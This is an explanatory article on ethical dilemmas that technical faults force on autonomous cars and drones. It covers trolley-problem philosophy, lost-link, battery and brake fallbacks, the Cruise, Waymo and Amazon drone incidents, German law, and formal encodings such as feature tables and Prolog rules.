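# Ethical dilemmas caused by technical faults in autonomous vehicles and drones, and how formal models represent them

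## What a fault-forced dilemma is

A fault-forced dilemma is a situation in which a technical fault leaves an autonomous system, such as a car or drone that steers itself with little or no human help, only options that cause or risk harm. The fault may be a flat battery, failed brakes, or a lost link, meaning a broken radio or network connection to the human operator. Most faults don't create a dilemma because the system can respond harmlessly, for example by pulling over or landing in a field. Researchers in machine ethics, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with getting such systems to act ethically, study these dilemmas because somebody has to decide what the software will do in them.

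*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (Abeywickrama et al., 2023) describes a drone flying over a football stadium during a match. Its battery will run out in a few seconds. It can come down in the stadium and hit spectators and players, or it can climb above 500 feet and collide with a small civilian aircraft carrying passengers.

The climb would break a safety rule. In the paper's model, a drone must not stay above 500 feet, because it may collide with other flying objects there. Here the aircraft is already in the way, so the drone would hit it and endanger the people the rule protects. The two options are not quite alike, though, because according to the paper the aircraft may survive the impact, in which case the climb might hurt nobody.

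This thought experiment is contrived. A drone with seconds of power left might not manage the climb, and most stadiums have a car park where it could come down instead. The contrivance removes the easy ways out, so that only the moral conflict remains. The paper's real-world example is the Watchkeeper, a British army surveillance drone. Several have crashed in training, but the paper describes no choice between victims in any of those crashes.

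### A dilemma or a safety problem

*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) takes its definition of an ethical dilemma from earlier work by Aroskar. A dilemma is a situation with no satisfying decision, in which an agent (whoever or whatever decides) cannot choose "without overriding one moral principle". The stadium case fits this definition because letting the drone fall overrides the principle that one should not injure people on the ground, while climbing overrides both the same principle for people in the air and the altitude rule. The paper also counts doing nothing as a decision, and doing nothing here means the drone falls on the crowd.

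If there were an empty field beside the stadium, the dilemma would disappear, because the drone could crash there. Dubot's *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace*, an early attempt to write rules of conduct for civil drones, lists "sacrificability" among the ways drones differ from crewed aircraft. With nobody on board, a controlled crash can be an acceptable way to spare people and property. Getting the drone to the field may be hard engineering, but it is an ordinary safety problem because no engineer would doubt that the field is the best place to aim for.

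Philosophers often set a stricter test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a conflict between two moral requirements is a genuine dilemma only if neither overrides the other. Plato's example of the borrowed weapon fails this test, because protecting people from harm comes before returning the weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind. Whether the stadium case passes is debatable. Someone who thinks it is clearly better to put a few passengers at risk than to let a drone fall into a packed stand would say the case has a right answer and is therefore not a genuine dilemma. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would allow no genuine dilemmas.

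Engineers can use a looser definition of a dilemma. *Cake, death, and trolleys* (Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues, 2018) requires only that neither option be unambiguously preferable on moral grounds. This definition suits software better because a program with a few seconds of battery left has to output an action whether the right answer is undiscovered or doesn't exist.

Many of these dilemmas also have earlier causes. According to Dubot's summary of the rules of the air, an aircraft over a congested area should fly high enough to land safely in an emergency without hurting people below. If a drone has seconds of charge left above a full stadium, somebody probably made a mistake much earlier, in planning the route or setting the battery reserve. Better planning would likely prevent more such cases than any ethical principle could resolve, but designers still have to provide for the emergencies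 that earlier mistakes cause. The philosopher Thomas Hill makes the same point about people, who are imperfect and often guilty but still need moral guidance on how to act from now on.

### The trolley case

The best-known ethical dilemma began as a story about a vehicle out of control. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) first described a pilot whose aeroplane is about to crash and who must decide whether to steer from a more to a less inhabited area. To sharpen a comparison, she then replaced the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track he chooses. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man.

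Foot compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from rioters only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases trade one life for five, yet most people find the judge's act appalling. Foot explained the difference by separating the duty not to injure people from the duty to help them, which is generally weaker. The driver has a duty not to injure any of the six people, and since he cannot avoid injuring someone, he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one man to help others, which the argument about the driver does not justify.

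Foot did not say why the tram was running away. Thomson gave a cause when she retold the story in *The Trolley Problem* in 1985: "You step on the brakes, but alas they don't work." So the standard example in this area of philosophy is a dilemma forced by a fault, with a human at the controls. Abeywickrama and colleagues call their stadium case a variant of it.

The comparison with Foot's case has limits. Foot stipulated that the man on the track would die, though she granted that in real life he might cling to a foothold on the side of the tunnel. The outcomes of real faults are uncertain in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Doctrine of Double Effect* raises a further worry about cars. In a common version of the case, the person choosing is a bystander at a switch with no special duty to anyone on the tracks. A car's designers may have different duties to its passengers,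 to other drivers and to pedestrians, who may not have accepted the risks that drivers accept. Intuitions about a case without these differing duties may be a poor precedent for programming a vehicle.

### Three classes of dilemma

Bjørgen and colleagues wanted to collect dilemmas for testing machines, and found the examples in the literature were quite different in kind.

Some dilemmas come from moral philosophy, where philosophers use them to expose the weak points of a theory. Two examples are the trolley problem and the case of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for the organs. In both, killing one person would save five, but a principle that gives a tolerable answer for the trolley gives a much less tolerable one for the surgeon.

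Some choices are trivial for people but not for machines. The paper's example is a system that must either bake its user a cake or kill the user. No person would hesitate, but for a program the two options are morally equivalent until someone specifies the difference or the program learns it.

The last class consists of choices that arise only because the decision-maker is a machine. Terrorists have driven hijacked lorries into crowds, and a lorry that takes control from its driver when people are in front of it could prevent such attacks. But it would also be easy to rob, since anyone could stop it by standing in the road. Its software therefore needs a way to decide when to overrule the driver.

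Faults can produce all of these. The stadium drone belongs with the trolley. For the second class, take the list that Abeywickrama and colleagues give of what a drone might do after a long loss of contact with its server:

- wait for the link to return
- crash into an empty field, if there is one
- hit infrastructure or vehicles on the ground
- hit something else in the air
- hit animals
- hit people

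Anyone would immediately choose the field over the people, but software will do so only if a programmer has given it that preference, which makes this another case of the cake problem.

The same lost link also creates a choice that only a machine has. A pilot whose radio fails still has authority over the aircraft, but a drone has no one on board in that position, so its software must have some rule for how long to wait for instructions and what it may do without them. In the paper's model, a drone can even refuse a commander's request for manual control if its battery is too low, which is similar to the lorry problem. The classes sort choices rather than faults, so a single fault can lead to choices of more than one class.

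An engineer can test whether software chooses correctly in a case like the cake, which has a known right answer, but the trolley problem has no agreed answer to check against. Partly for this reason, Bjørgen and colleagues think the philosophers' dilemmas make less useful benchmarks than the other two classes.

### Three ethical theories

Choosing between options that differ in more than one respect requires a way to decide which differences matter. Much of the work on machine ethics draws on the following theories to do this.

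Utilitarians judge a choice by its results alone, so how a harm comes about makes no difference in itself. The right option produces the most welfare or, where every option is bad, the least harm, counting everyone it affects.

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, judges a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm, such as the norm against killing innocent people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes its most familiar forms, in which some choices are forbidden however good their results, even when one forbidden act would prevent several others of the same kind.

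The doctrine of double effect comes from Catholic moral theology. It allows a harm as a proportionate side effect of a good or neutral act, but not as the means or the aim of that act. Defenders use it to explain why it is permissible to turn a trolley towards one person to save five, but not to push a bystander onto the track so that his body stops the trolley.

In the stadium case, a utilitarian would probably choose the climb, because a small aircraft holds fewer people than a stand and may survive a collision. The calculation changes if wreckage then falls on the crowd. Duty-based ethics gives no quick answer, since both options seem to injure innocent people, although some of its adherents would distinguish steering into an aircraft from failing to prevent a fall.

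Under the doctrine of double effect, the verdict depends on whether the climb or the collision saves the spectators, which the story doesn't specify. If the climb carries the drone clear of the stadium and the aircraft happens to be there, the collision is a side effect, and the doctrine may permit it. But a drone with a flat battery will fall whether it is at 300 feet or 600. If only the collision keeps it off the crowd, hitting the aircraft is the means of saving the spectators, and the doctrine forbids the climb.

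### Choosing in advance, and without a human

Foot's driver decides on the spot, but a drone has no driver, and a few seconds leave little time for anyone else to deliberate. Its designers therefore make the choice beforehand, for every stadium the drone may fly over. Abeywickrama and colleagues follow an approach called ethics by design, in which designers try to analyse in advance every situation the system may meet. Before the drone flies, they fix the possible actions, the consequence of each action, and a number for how good or bad each consequence is. Bjørgen and colleagues allow for another route, in which the system learns to tell ethical options from unethical ones, for example by machine learning, though people still choose what it learns from.

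Dubot stresses that in aviation, controllers and other pilots need to be able to predict what an aircraft will do, even in emergencies. This favours programming and announcing the alternatives in advance, which requires designers to foresee the situation. The method of Abeywickrama and colleagues assumes that they have done so, and it does not cover cases in which the consequences are unknown beforehand.

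A drone with a working link and enough time can refer the decision to a person. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a failing drone that can crash only into a hangar full of aircraft and equipment or into a public car park. In their model, the drone must get a commander's authorisation before it crashes into the hangar, and if the commander refuses, it heads for the car park. The commander may have information about the hangar that the software lacks. Bonnemains and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the machine presents its operator with the possible decisions and the arguments for and against each.

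When the link is lost, no one can authorise or veto the crash site, and the commander cannot tell the drone what they know about the hangar. Waiting for the connection to return is also unsafe, because neither the operators nor the other drones know where the disconnected drone is. The drone has only what its designers built in, including the fallback, which is the behaviour it is designed to switch to when it detects a fault.

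Designers who want to provide for the stadium case must solve several problems in order. First, the drone's sensors must detect that the battery is nearly flat, and its software must work out what the drone can still do in that state. The designers then need a formal model of the situation, which is a description in logic or mathematics precise enough for a program to compute with. The model has to include the crowd, the aircraft and the two manoeuvres, and for some theories also whether the collision is a means or a side effect. Next, the designers need a principle for comparing the options, and somebody has to decide whose principle it will be. The program must then apply the principle to the model and choose an option, even when the principle ranks two options equally or rules out both. Finally, before the drone takes off, engineers try to show that the software will pick the option its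 principle prescribes.

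## What happens when a link, a battery or the brakes fail

A technical fault reduces a machine's options and often the time available to choose among them. A drone or car that loses its link can still move and stop as well as before, but nobody can guide it remotely. One with a dying battery can still perform every manoeuvre until the power runs out. Brake failure is worse than either for a car, because almost every fallback is to stop.

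### Lost link in a drone

A pilot's controller sends the drone commands many times a second, and the drone's software treats the link as lost if none arrives for a set time. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, the default limit is half a second. A shorter limit would cause more false alarms when the drone passed behind a building, and a much longer one would leave it flying with nobody in control. Once the limit is reached, the default is for the drone to hover for five seconds before it does anything else, which gives the pilot a chance to react.

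When the link fails, nobody can choose a landing site from the camera picture or send the drone a warning about an approaching helicopter. But the motors, sensors and battery still work, so the drone usually has minutes left rather than seconds.

When a drone loses its link, a common fallback is return-to-home, in which it climbs to a preset height, flies straight back to its take-off point, and lands. Operators can instead set it to hover until the link returns, or to land on the spot. All of these can cause harm in the wrong place. A drone returning home may hit a mast taller than the preset height, or find that people have gathered at the take-off point. One that lands on the spot may come down on a road. Unless the drone has good maps or sensors, it will follow its setting despite such hazards, so the operator has in effect chosen the risk before take-off.

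### The mine drone

In some places none of the usual fallbacks is safe. Ryan, Badyal and colleagues designed a return-to-home function for a drone that inspects newly blasted mine tunnels (*Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments*). Rock may still be falling there, so people must stay out, and a pilot flies the drone from a safe area. Satellite navigation does not work underground, and the tunnels are dark, hot and very dusty. A flight lasts about 15 minutes at most.

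If the link fails above ground, an engineer may accept losing the drone in an empty field. In a mine, a crash in an empty tunnel could still cause an explosion that endangers people working elsewhere, because the drone's lithium-polymer battery can overheat uncontrollably and ignite methane or coal dust. The drone has to fly back towards the people, since landing gently where the link failed is not much better than crashing. The uneven floor may damage the drone, the battery remains a source of ignition, and nobody can safely go in to fetch it.

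The team's first version brings the drone back by retracing its flight. The software records the pilot's commands for roll, pitch, yaw and speed. When the link fails, it inverts the commands and runs them in reverse order. If the pilot flew past junctions A, B and C and avoided a large obstacle on the way, the drone returns from C to B to A and avoids the same obstacle. The route is longer than necessary because the drone goes in and out of every side tunnel again, but it was clear a few minutes earlier.

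The route back may no longer be clear, since rocks fall. Reversing the commands also doesn't exactly reverse the path, because dust in the rotors, draughts and small sensor errors push the drone off course. In simulation it drifted enough that the team concluded it must also check its position against its surroundings. That check is difficult because the camera faces forwards and so has a different view on the way back. Simulation also showed that the drone at first did not reverse the commands at all, because of a logic error in the software model.

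A drone that loses its link may not have enough battery to return the way it came, since retracing the route takes about as long as the outward flight. If a drone with 15 minutes of flying time loses its link after nine minutes, it has six minutes left for a return of about nine, so it would have to fly faster or take a shorter route.

Ryan and colleagues list four hazards to which the return function itself can contribute:

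- flying too close to a person or a moving object
- flying under control into a wall or a stationary object
- losing control, for example through a broken propeller
- leaving the closed-off zone and entering parts of the mine where people work

The safety measures mainly address collisions with walls and obstacles. Some are rules for the mine's staff, who must not add or move objects in the area during a flight. Others are requirements for the software, such as detecting and avoiding obstacles. If the link is lost and the software can find no way home, the drone tries to reach the nearest reflective marker on the roof of the main corridor. It hovers there and lands only if the link has not returned by the end of the drone's maximum operating time. The drone may therefore still make the kind of landing that the design was meant to avoid, though in a better place than a newly blasted side tunnel.

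As long as a safe route home exists, this is a safety problem with a clear answer. It becomes a fault-forced dilemma if rock blocks the route while the battery runs low. The drone can then land in the empty tunnel, risking an explosion, or continue towards the staff, risking a collision. The design handles this with a fixed order of fallbacks (return, then hover at a marker, then land), which nobody had to state an ethical principle to choose.

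### Lost link in a car

A lost link is easier to handle in a car than in a drone, because the car is already on the ground and can stop. Engineers and lawyers call the state it should reach the minimal risk condition. German law defines this as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, which the car reaches by itself or when its remote supervisor prompts it. This is meant to give the greatest possible safety to the occupants, other road users and third parties, with due regard to the traffic. A 2026 research note for the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, uses a similar ability to distinguish level 3 from level 4 automation. The driver of a level 3 car is expected to take over when the system reaches its limits, whereas a level 4 car can bring itself to a safe state if necessary.

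German law requires an autonomous car to stop if it loses its radio link. The requirement is in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which also includes a rule on unavoidable harm. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), the Bundestag transport committee's report on the bill, gives the wording of paragraph 2, number 10. The car must have sufficiently stable radio links that are protected against unauthorised interference, especially the link to its Technical Supervision, the person who oversees it remotely. If that link breaks off or someone gains unauthorised access to it, the car must put itself into the minimal risk condition.

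The duty applies even if the car is otherwise in perfect order, since the Act gives the remote supervisor decisions that the car may not make alone. According to an English summary by the Library of Congress (2021), a car must also enter the minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. If a lorry has broken down in the lane and the only way past it crosses a solid line, the car can propose that manoeuvre to the supervisor. The supervisor may clear it if the car's data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic. Without a link, no one can clear it, and the car has to stay behind the lorry.

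The phrase "safest possible place" leaves designers much discretion, because the provision that sets out the duty gives no distance or time limit. A car that loses its signal in a tunnel could stop there at once or drive another kilometre to a lay-by, which at 60 km/h means a minute without supervision. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published a risk assessment by Meyna, Heinrich and colleagues of different ways to reach the minimal risk condition, *Risikobewertung unterschiedlicher Umsetzungsszenarien des Überführens eines automatisch gesteuerten Fahrzeugs*.

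The term "minimal risk condition" is also slightly misleading, because the lowest risk a car can reach may still be high. A car standing in the fast lane of a motorway with its hazard lights on is in serious danger of being hit from behind, and so are its passengers if they get out. German rules therefore require someone to clear a car in this condition from the road without delay. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, asks the authorities to interpret this requirement in a practical way, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles.

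### A dying battery

A drone's battery usually gives more warning before it fails than its radio link does. The software estimates the remaining charge from the voltage and the current drawn so far, and acts when the estimate falls below set thresholds. PX4's default thresholds are 15, 7 and 5 per cent. An operator can set the drone to warn the pilot at the first, return home at the second and land wherever it is at the third.

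However, a fixed battery percentage is a poor guide to whether the drone can get home. A drone with an airspeed of 15 metres per second takes two minutes to fly three kilometres with a wind of 10 metres per second behind it, but ten minutes to return against the same wind. If it uses half its charge on the way out, it cannot get back, and software that checks only the percentage will detect this far too late.

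Software can also leave a drone short of power. In *Assuring Autonomy of UAVs in Mission-critical Scenarios by Performability Modeling and Analysis*, Andrade and Machida (2023) studied programs that aren't needed for flying, such as one that searches camera images for missing people. They ran an object-detection program on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with its own battery pack. In an hour the computer used 40 per cent of the charge without the program and 78 per cent with the program at its heavier workload. At those rates a full charge would last two and a half hours without the program and about 77 minutes with it.

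The researchers ran the test on a bench because a drone in flight might have gone out of control and caused damage. The proportional effect on battery use would be much smaller in flight, since a drone's motors draw far more power than a Raspberry Pi. But a drone that already needs most of its battery for the trip home has little to spare. The paper models two remedies, restarting the faulty program and moving its work to a computer on the ground. The second needs a stable wireless connection, so losing the link makes a faulty program harder to manage.

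As the charge falls, the drone loses landing options roughly in order of distance, first home, then the nearest open field, until it can reach only what lies directly below. A forced landing at 5 per cent charge is harmless over farmland but may do great harm over a motorway. If the software acts early enough, it never has to choose between bad landing sites. If it acts too late, or a damaged battery loses its charge all at once, the drone can end up like the stadium drone from the first section, with a few seconds of power left above a full stand. A drone held up only by its rotors cannot glide. If they stop at 100 metres, it reaches the ground in about four and a half seconds, ignoring air resistance, and the software can do almost nothing in that time except release a parachute, if there is one.

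An empty battery is much less dangerous in an electric car than in a drone, because the car usually gives many kilometres of warning and rolls to a halt on the ground. It can still be dangerous if the car stops in a hazardous place, or if the steering or brakes lose power before it stops.

### Failed brakes

Brakes can fail without any sign until the car needs them. Sensors can detect falling pressure in a hydraulic line, and the software can test some of the pumps and valves when the car starts. The car can detect other defects only while braking, by comparing the commanded deceleration with the actual deceleration, and it may be braking because someone has just stepped into the road.

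How far to trust such self-tests is debated in Germany. Bitkom considers a planned full inspection of autonomous cars every 90 days disproportionate, because the cars continuously diagnose themselves. For the same reason, it sees no strict need to make a test drive a compulsory part of the check before departure. However, a test drive uses the brakes and may reveal a defect that a sensor has missed.

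Complete brake failure is rare because cars have more than one way to slow down. UN Regulation No. 13-H, which sets braking standards for passenger cars in Europe and many other countries, requires the main brakes to provide an average deceleration of at least 6.43 metres per second squared. If they fail, a secondary system must still provide at least 2.44. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At these minimum rates, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) stops in 15 metres on the main brakes and about 40 on the secondary system.

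If a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead, the car stops ten metres short with its main brakes. With only the secondary system, it reaches the pedestrian after a little over two seconds, still travelling at about 30 km/h. With no brakes, it gets there in 1.8 seconds without slowing down. These figures assume that the software detects the failure instantly, so in practice the car would have less time.

Even a partial failure can thus mean that braking alone is not enough. The fallback is to slow down by any means left, such as the drag of an electric motor or the parking brake, and to steer towards free space. There is no dilemma if the next lane is empty and the car can move into it, but if a cyclist is riding there, the car has to hit someone or leave the road. Using the parking brake can also make matters worse, because it can lock the rear wheels and send the car into a spin. A rule requiring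 the car to enter the minimal risk condition is of little help, since that condition is a standstill, which the car cannot reach in time.

### Real incidents

Three well-known recent incidents show how fallbacks and faults cause harm. None began with a lost link, a flat battery or failed brakes, and none involved a choice like the one in the trolley problem.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres), reaching about 7 mph. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the car's side. The software was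 following its fallback for side impacts, after which it is often sensible to move out of traffic.

The Cruise car probably could not have avoided the first impact. It could have avoided the second injury by staying where it was, which would not have been a hard moral choice. The brakes and steering worked, but the software misinterpreted the situation and triggered a fallback that caused further injury. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after certain crashes. That change also has a drawback, since a car that stays put after a real side impact may block a busy lane.

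On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, says its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood waiting in streets that were already congested.

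Each car could go or wait, and waiting was reasonable for a single car, but a hundred waiting cars can block an ambulance. The fallback caused the harm because its designers had, in effect, assumed that cars would need help one at a time. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the company was expanding to 15 American cities and beyond, and that its cars kept encountering situations for which they had no set response.

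The third incident involved real mechanical damage. On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone delivered a bottle of shampoo to a back garden in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. According to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, a case file compiled from press reports, the drone hit the cable as it climbed away and lost a propeller. It came down on a neighbour's roof and got tangled in power lines, and the electricity company had to cut the power to a nearby home to remove it. *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) quotes the customer, who saw the collision coming as the drone rose towards the wire and compared the damaged drone to "a sick bird" struggling to get away. Amazon said that no one was hurt.

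The fault, a lost propeller, resulted from an earlier error, when the drone climbed into a cable. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software chose the roof over another place to crash. A barely controllable drone may have no options to compare, in which case no ethical principle could have helped it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, is investigating, so a fuller account of what the drone could still do may follow.

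### The American drone rule

Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* points out that the crash came at an awkward time for the industry. Delivery companies are expanding in anticipation of Part 108, a planned FAA rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects the rule to make such flights routine for deliveries, emergency response and infrastructure inspection, but warns that much depends on getting the safety architecture right.

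The rule is not yet final. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to finish it, and by 30 November the draft had spent 143 days with the White House office that reviews regulations, according to *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule* (Gayed, 2026). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the draft was still under federal review on 3 December.

Fallbacks matter more when the operator is many kilometres from the drone. If the link fails, a pilot who can see the drone can sometimes shout a warning to people below, but a distant operator cannot and may not know who is there.

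### Are forced choices realistic?

Critics of the trolley problem say it has little to do with driving. It allows exactly two options, whereas a real driver can brake, swerve slightly, or do both. It also fixes the outcome of each option in advance and assumes perfect knowledge of everyone on the road, although a real car has to rely on uncertain sensor readings. Critics also find the premise far-fetched, since most drivers cannot remember ever having to decide whom to hit.

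The complaints about options and certainty apply only to simplified examples. A model can include a third option, or attach probabilities to outcomes, and still contain a hard choice. For example, a car that swerves part of the way towards a wall to give a child a better chance shifts some of the danger from the child to its passenger. The complaint about realism is more serious, because if such cases never happen, engineers are wasting their time on them.

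Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* that slowing down, changing course or stopping under control can resolve more than 99.5 per cent of safety-critical situations without any decision about whom to harm. They conclude that engineers should concentrate on common errors, such as failing to recognise what is on the road. The conclusion is sensible, but the figure is poorly supported. The paper credits it to engineering analyses but cites a 2016 article by Nyholm and Smids, which is a philosophical discussion of whether the trolley problem is a good model for self-driving cars.

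Even if the figure is right, it doesn't fully answer the case for studying faults, because a fault can take away the ability to slow, steer or stop. With working brakes, the car in the example above would stop well short of the pedestrian, but with only its secondary system it can't avoid a collision by braking. A drone with a dying battery can't just stop where it is, because it has to come down somewhere.

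Engineers can greatly reduce the risk from these failures by building in backups. Waymo's safety reports describe backup braking, backup steering and a separate power supply for critical systems. In a hypothetical case where the main brakes fail once in 100,000 hours of driving, the backup fails equally often, and the two failures are independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Even then, a dilemma arises only if someone is in the way and every escape route is blocked.

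This calculation overlooks the possibility that the backup can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose that such a failure is found only when mechanics test the backup, every 1,000 hours. At any given moment there is then about a half per cent chance that the backup has already failed, and the car will lose both systems about once in 20 million hours. That is still rare, but 500 times as often as the first calculation suggested. This is why the German argument about inspections and self-diagnosis matters in practice.

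Failures are not always independent. A single software error or damaged power cable can disable both the main system and its backup. Waymo's cars in San Francisco depended on the same remote workers, so spare parts in each car would not have shortened the queue for help. Spare parts also add weight to a drone. Ryan and colleagues found it hard to add equipment to theirs because every extra gram shortens the flight. A designer who adds a second radio to guard against a lost link therefore makes a flat battery a little more likely.

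A count of forced choices would help to settle the dispute, but the usual statistics don't provide one. Chen and colleagues rely on crash reports and on California's records of disengagements, the occasions when a test car's automation switches off or its human driver takes over. Their data end in 2023. A disengagement may mean only that the car hesitated at some roadworks, and readers cannot tell from it whether a fault had left the car with only harmful options.

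Amazon told reporters that its drones make nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, which is about 2.2 million a year. If only one delivery in a million ended in a forced choice, Amazon alone would have about two a year. Nobody knows whether the true rate is higher or much lower.

On the evidence so far, the critics are probably right that stark choices between victims are very rare. The incidents also support the earlier point that prevention does more good than resolving dilemmas, since better information or more remote staff would have avoided most of the trouble in San Francisco. But the objection is weaker against milder choices, which are common and in which a fallback moves risk from one group to another. Someone has to decide how far a car that has lost its link may drive to find a safer place to stop, and at what charge a drone should stop trying to return home and land near bystanders.

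## Describing the situation so that software can reason about it

Software that has to compare options needs a description of who is in danger, whereas a fixed fallback, such as landing at 5 per cent charge, does not.

People who hear the stadium story fill in a lot without noticing. A program can't do that, so the encodings below rest on these assumptions:

- The drone has enough charge to climb above 500 feet, but not to reach another landing site.
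- If it does nothing, it falls into the stadium and injures people there.
- If it climbs, it hits the aircraft and injures the people on board.
- The wreckage from a collision lands where there is nobody.
- The crash destroys the drone in either case, and no one else can intervene.

The original story leaves both the aircraft's fate and the wreckage open.

### Facts, decisions and events

Bonnemains and colleagues represent a world state as a vector of facts, an ordered list with one value for each fact. A fact is a variable with two opposite values that concern the same thing, such as "the five people on the track are alive" and "the five people on the track are dead".

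Two functions turn a decision into an outcome. *Event* takes a decision and returns the resulting event. *Consequence* takes that event and the current state and returns the new state. In the example of the man on the bridge whose body would stop the trolley, he and the five people on the track are alive at the start. If the decision is to push him, *Event* returns "trolley hits the man", and *Consequence* returns a state in which he is dead and the five are alive.

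Three facts are enough for the stadium:

| | People in the stadium | People in the aircraft | Altitude rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | unharmed | unharmed | kept |
| Do nothing (event: drone falls) | harmed | unharmed | kept |
| Climb (event: drone hits aircraft) | unharmed | harmed | broken |

The table omits the drone's condition because Bonnemains and colleagues include only facts that the decision changes, and this drone is lost whatever it does.

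Much earlier work in machine ethics dealt with reasoning about actions. Bonnemains and colleagues start from decisions because a program that assesses only actions cannot easily handle an agent that lets somebody else act or does not intervene. Such a program could assess the drone's climb. If the drone did nothing, people would get hurt, but the program would have no action to assess. In their model, doing nothing is a decision with its own event and new state. The model separates events from decisions because the world also changes by itself, for example when a battery runs out.

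### Features and rules

Bjørgen and colleagues propose two simple formats for storing dilemmas in a shared database. One, for programs that learn from examples, describes each option by eight features, marking each feature 1 if the option has it and 0 if it doesn't. The team adapted the features mainly from the philosopher W. D. Ross's 1930 list of basic duties.

The paper's example is Millar's tunnel dilemma. Sarah is riding in a driverless car on a single-lane mountain road when a child trips and falls in front of a narrow tunnel. The car can't brake in time. It can drive straight and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill Sarah. The table gives the paper's values for the car, and values for the stadium drone that follow the same conventions.

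| Feature | Car drives on | Car swerves | Drone does nothing | Drone climbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1: harms the owner or user | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f2: harms another person | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f3: harms an animal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f4: harms property | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f5: allows outside factors to cause harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f6: violates the user's autonomy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f7: violates fidelity or truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
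| f8: violates privacy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature f6 is 1 throughout because the machine makes the choice for its user. The drone's values leave out the loss of the drone itself, which is the same for both options.

The drone that falls on a crowd has the same values as the car that hits one child. The drone's two options differ only in f4, the damage to the aircraft, so a program that preferred the option with fewer 1s would drop the drone on the crowd to avoid damaging the aircraft. The altitude rule is missing because no feature covers breaking a safety rule. The format allows numbers above 1, which could record that more people are at risk, but somebody would have to choose those numbers.

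The other format is for programs that reason by logic. It uses the syntax of Prolog, a programming language in which a rule has its conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right. The sign ":-" between them means "if", and a comma means "and". In slightly shortened form, the rules for the tunnel should read:

```
do(car, hit_wall) :- do(car, drive_left), type(road, narrow).
violates(hit_wall, f1) :- do(car, hit_wall), passenger(X, car).
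violates(drive_straight, f2) :- do(car, drive_straight),
                                at_location(child, entrance, tunnel).
```

The top line means that the car hits the wall if it drives left and the road is narrow. The paper prints its rules backwards, with the conditions on the left, so that hitting the wall implies that the car drove left and the road is narrow. A program given the fact that the car is driving left could not infer from those rules that it will hit the wall. Prolog would reject all of them anyway, because a Prolog rule can have only one conclusion and each of these has at least two.

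*Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) uses the correct order in a closely related language. In its version of a safety code for model aircraft, a violation follows if there is an aircraft carrying people and the pilot does not give way to it. Another of its rules differs greatly from the original code. The code forbids careless or reckless flying, but the program infers carelessness from the pilot's past violations rather than from anything about the flight itself.

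Two rules cover the injuries in the stadium case:

```
violates(do_nothing, f2) :- do(drone, do_nothing), below(people, drone).
violates(climb, f2) :- do(drone, climb), above(aircraft, drone),
                       aboard(people, aircraft).
```

Prolog treats whatever it cannot derive as false. If nobody has entered the aircraft as a fact, the program identifies no problem with climbing, just as if a sensor had confirmed that the sky was empty. The paper's tunnel example has this kind of gap. Its features list harm to Sarah, property damage and a violation of her autonomy as effects of swerving, but its rules include only the harm to Sarah.

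### A causal model

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library that lets a program test a single description of a situation against several ethical principles. Bjørgen and colleagues list six parts of a HERA description: actions, background conditions, consequences, a mechanism that determines when each consequence occurs, utilities (numbers for how good or bad things are), and the intentions behind each action.

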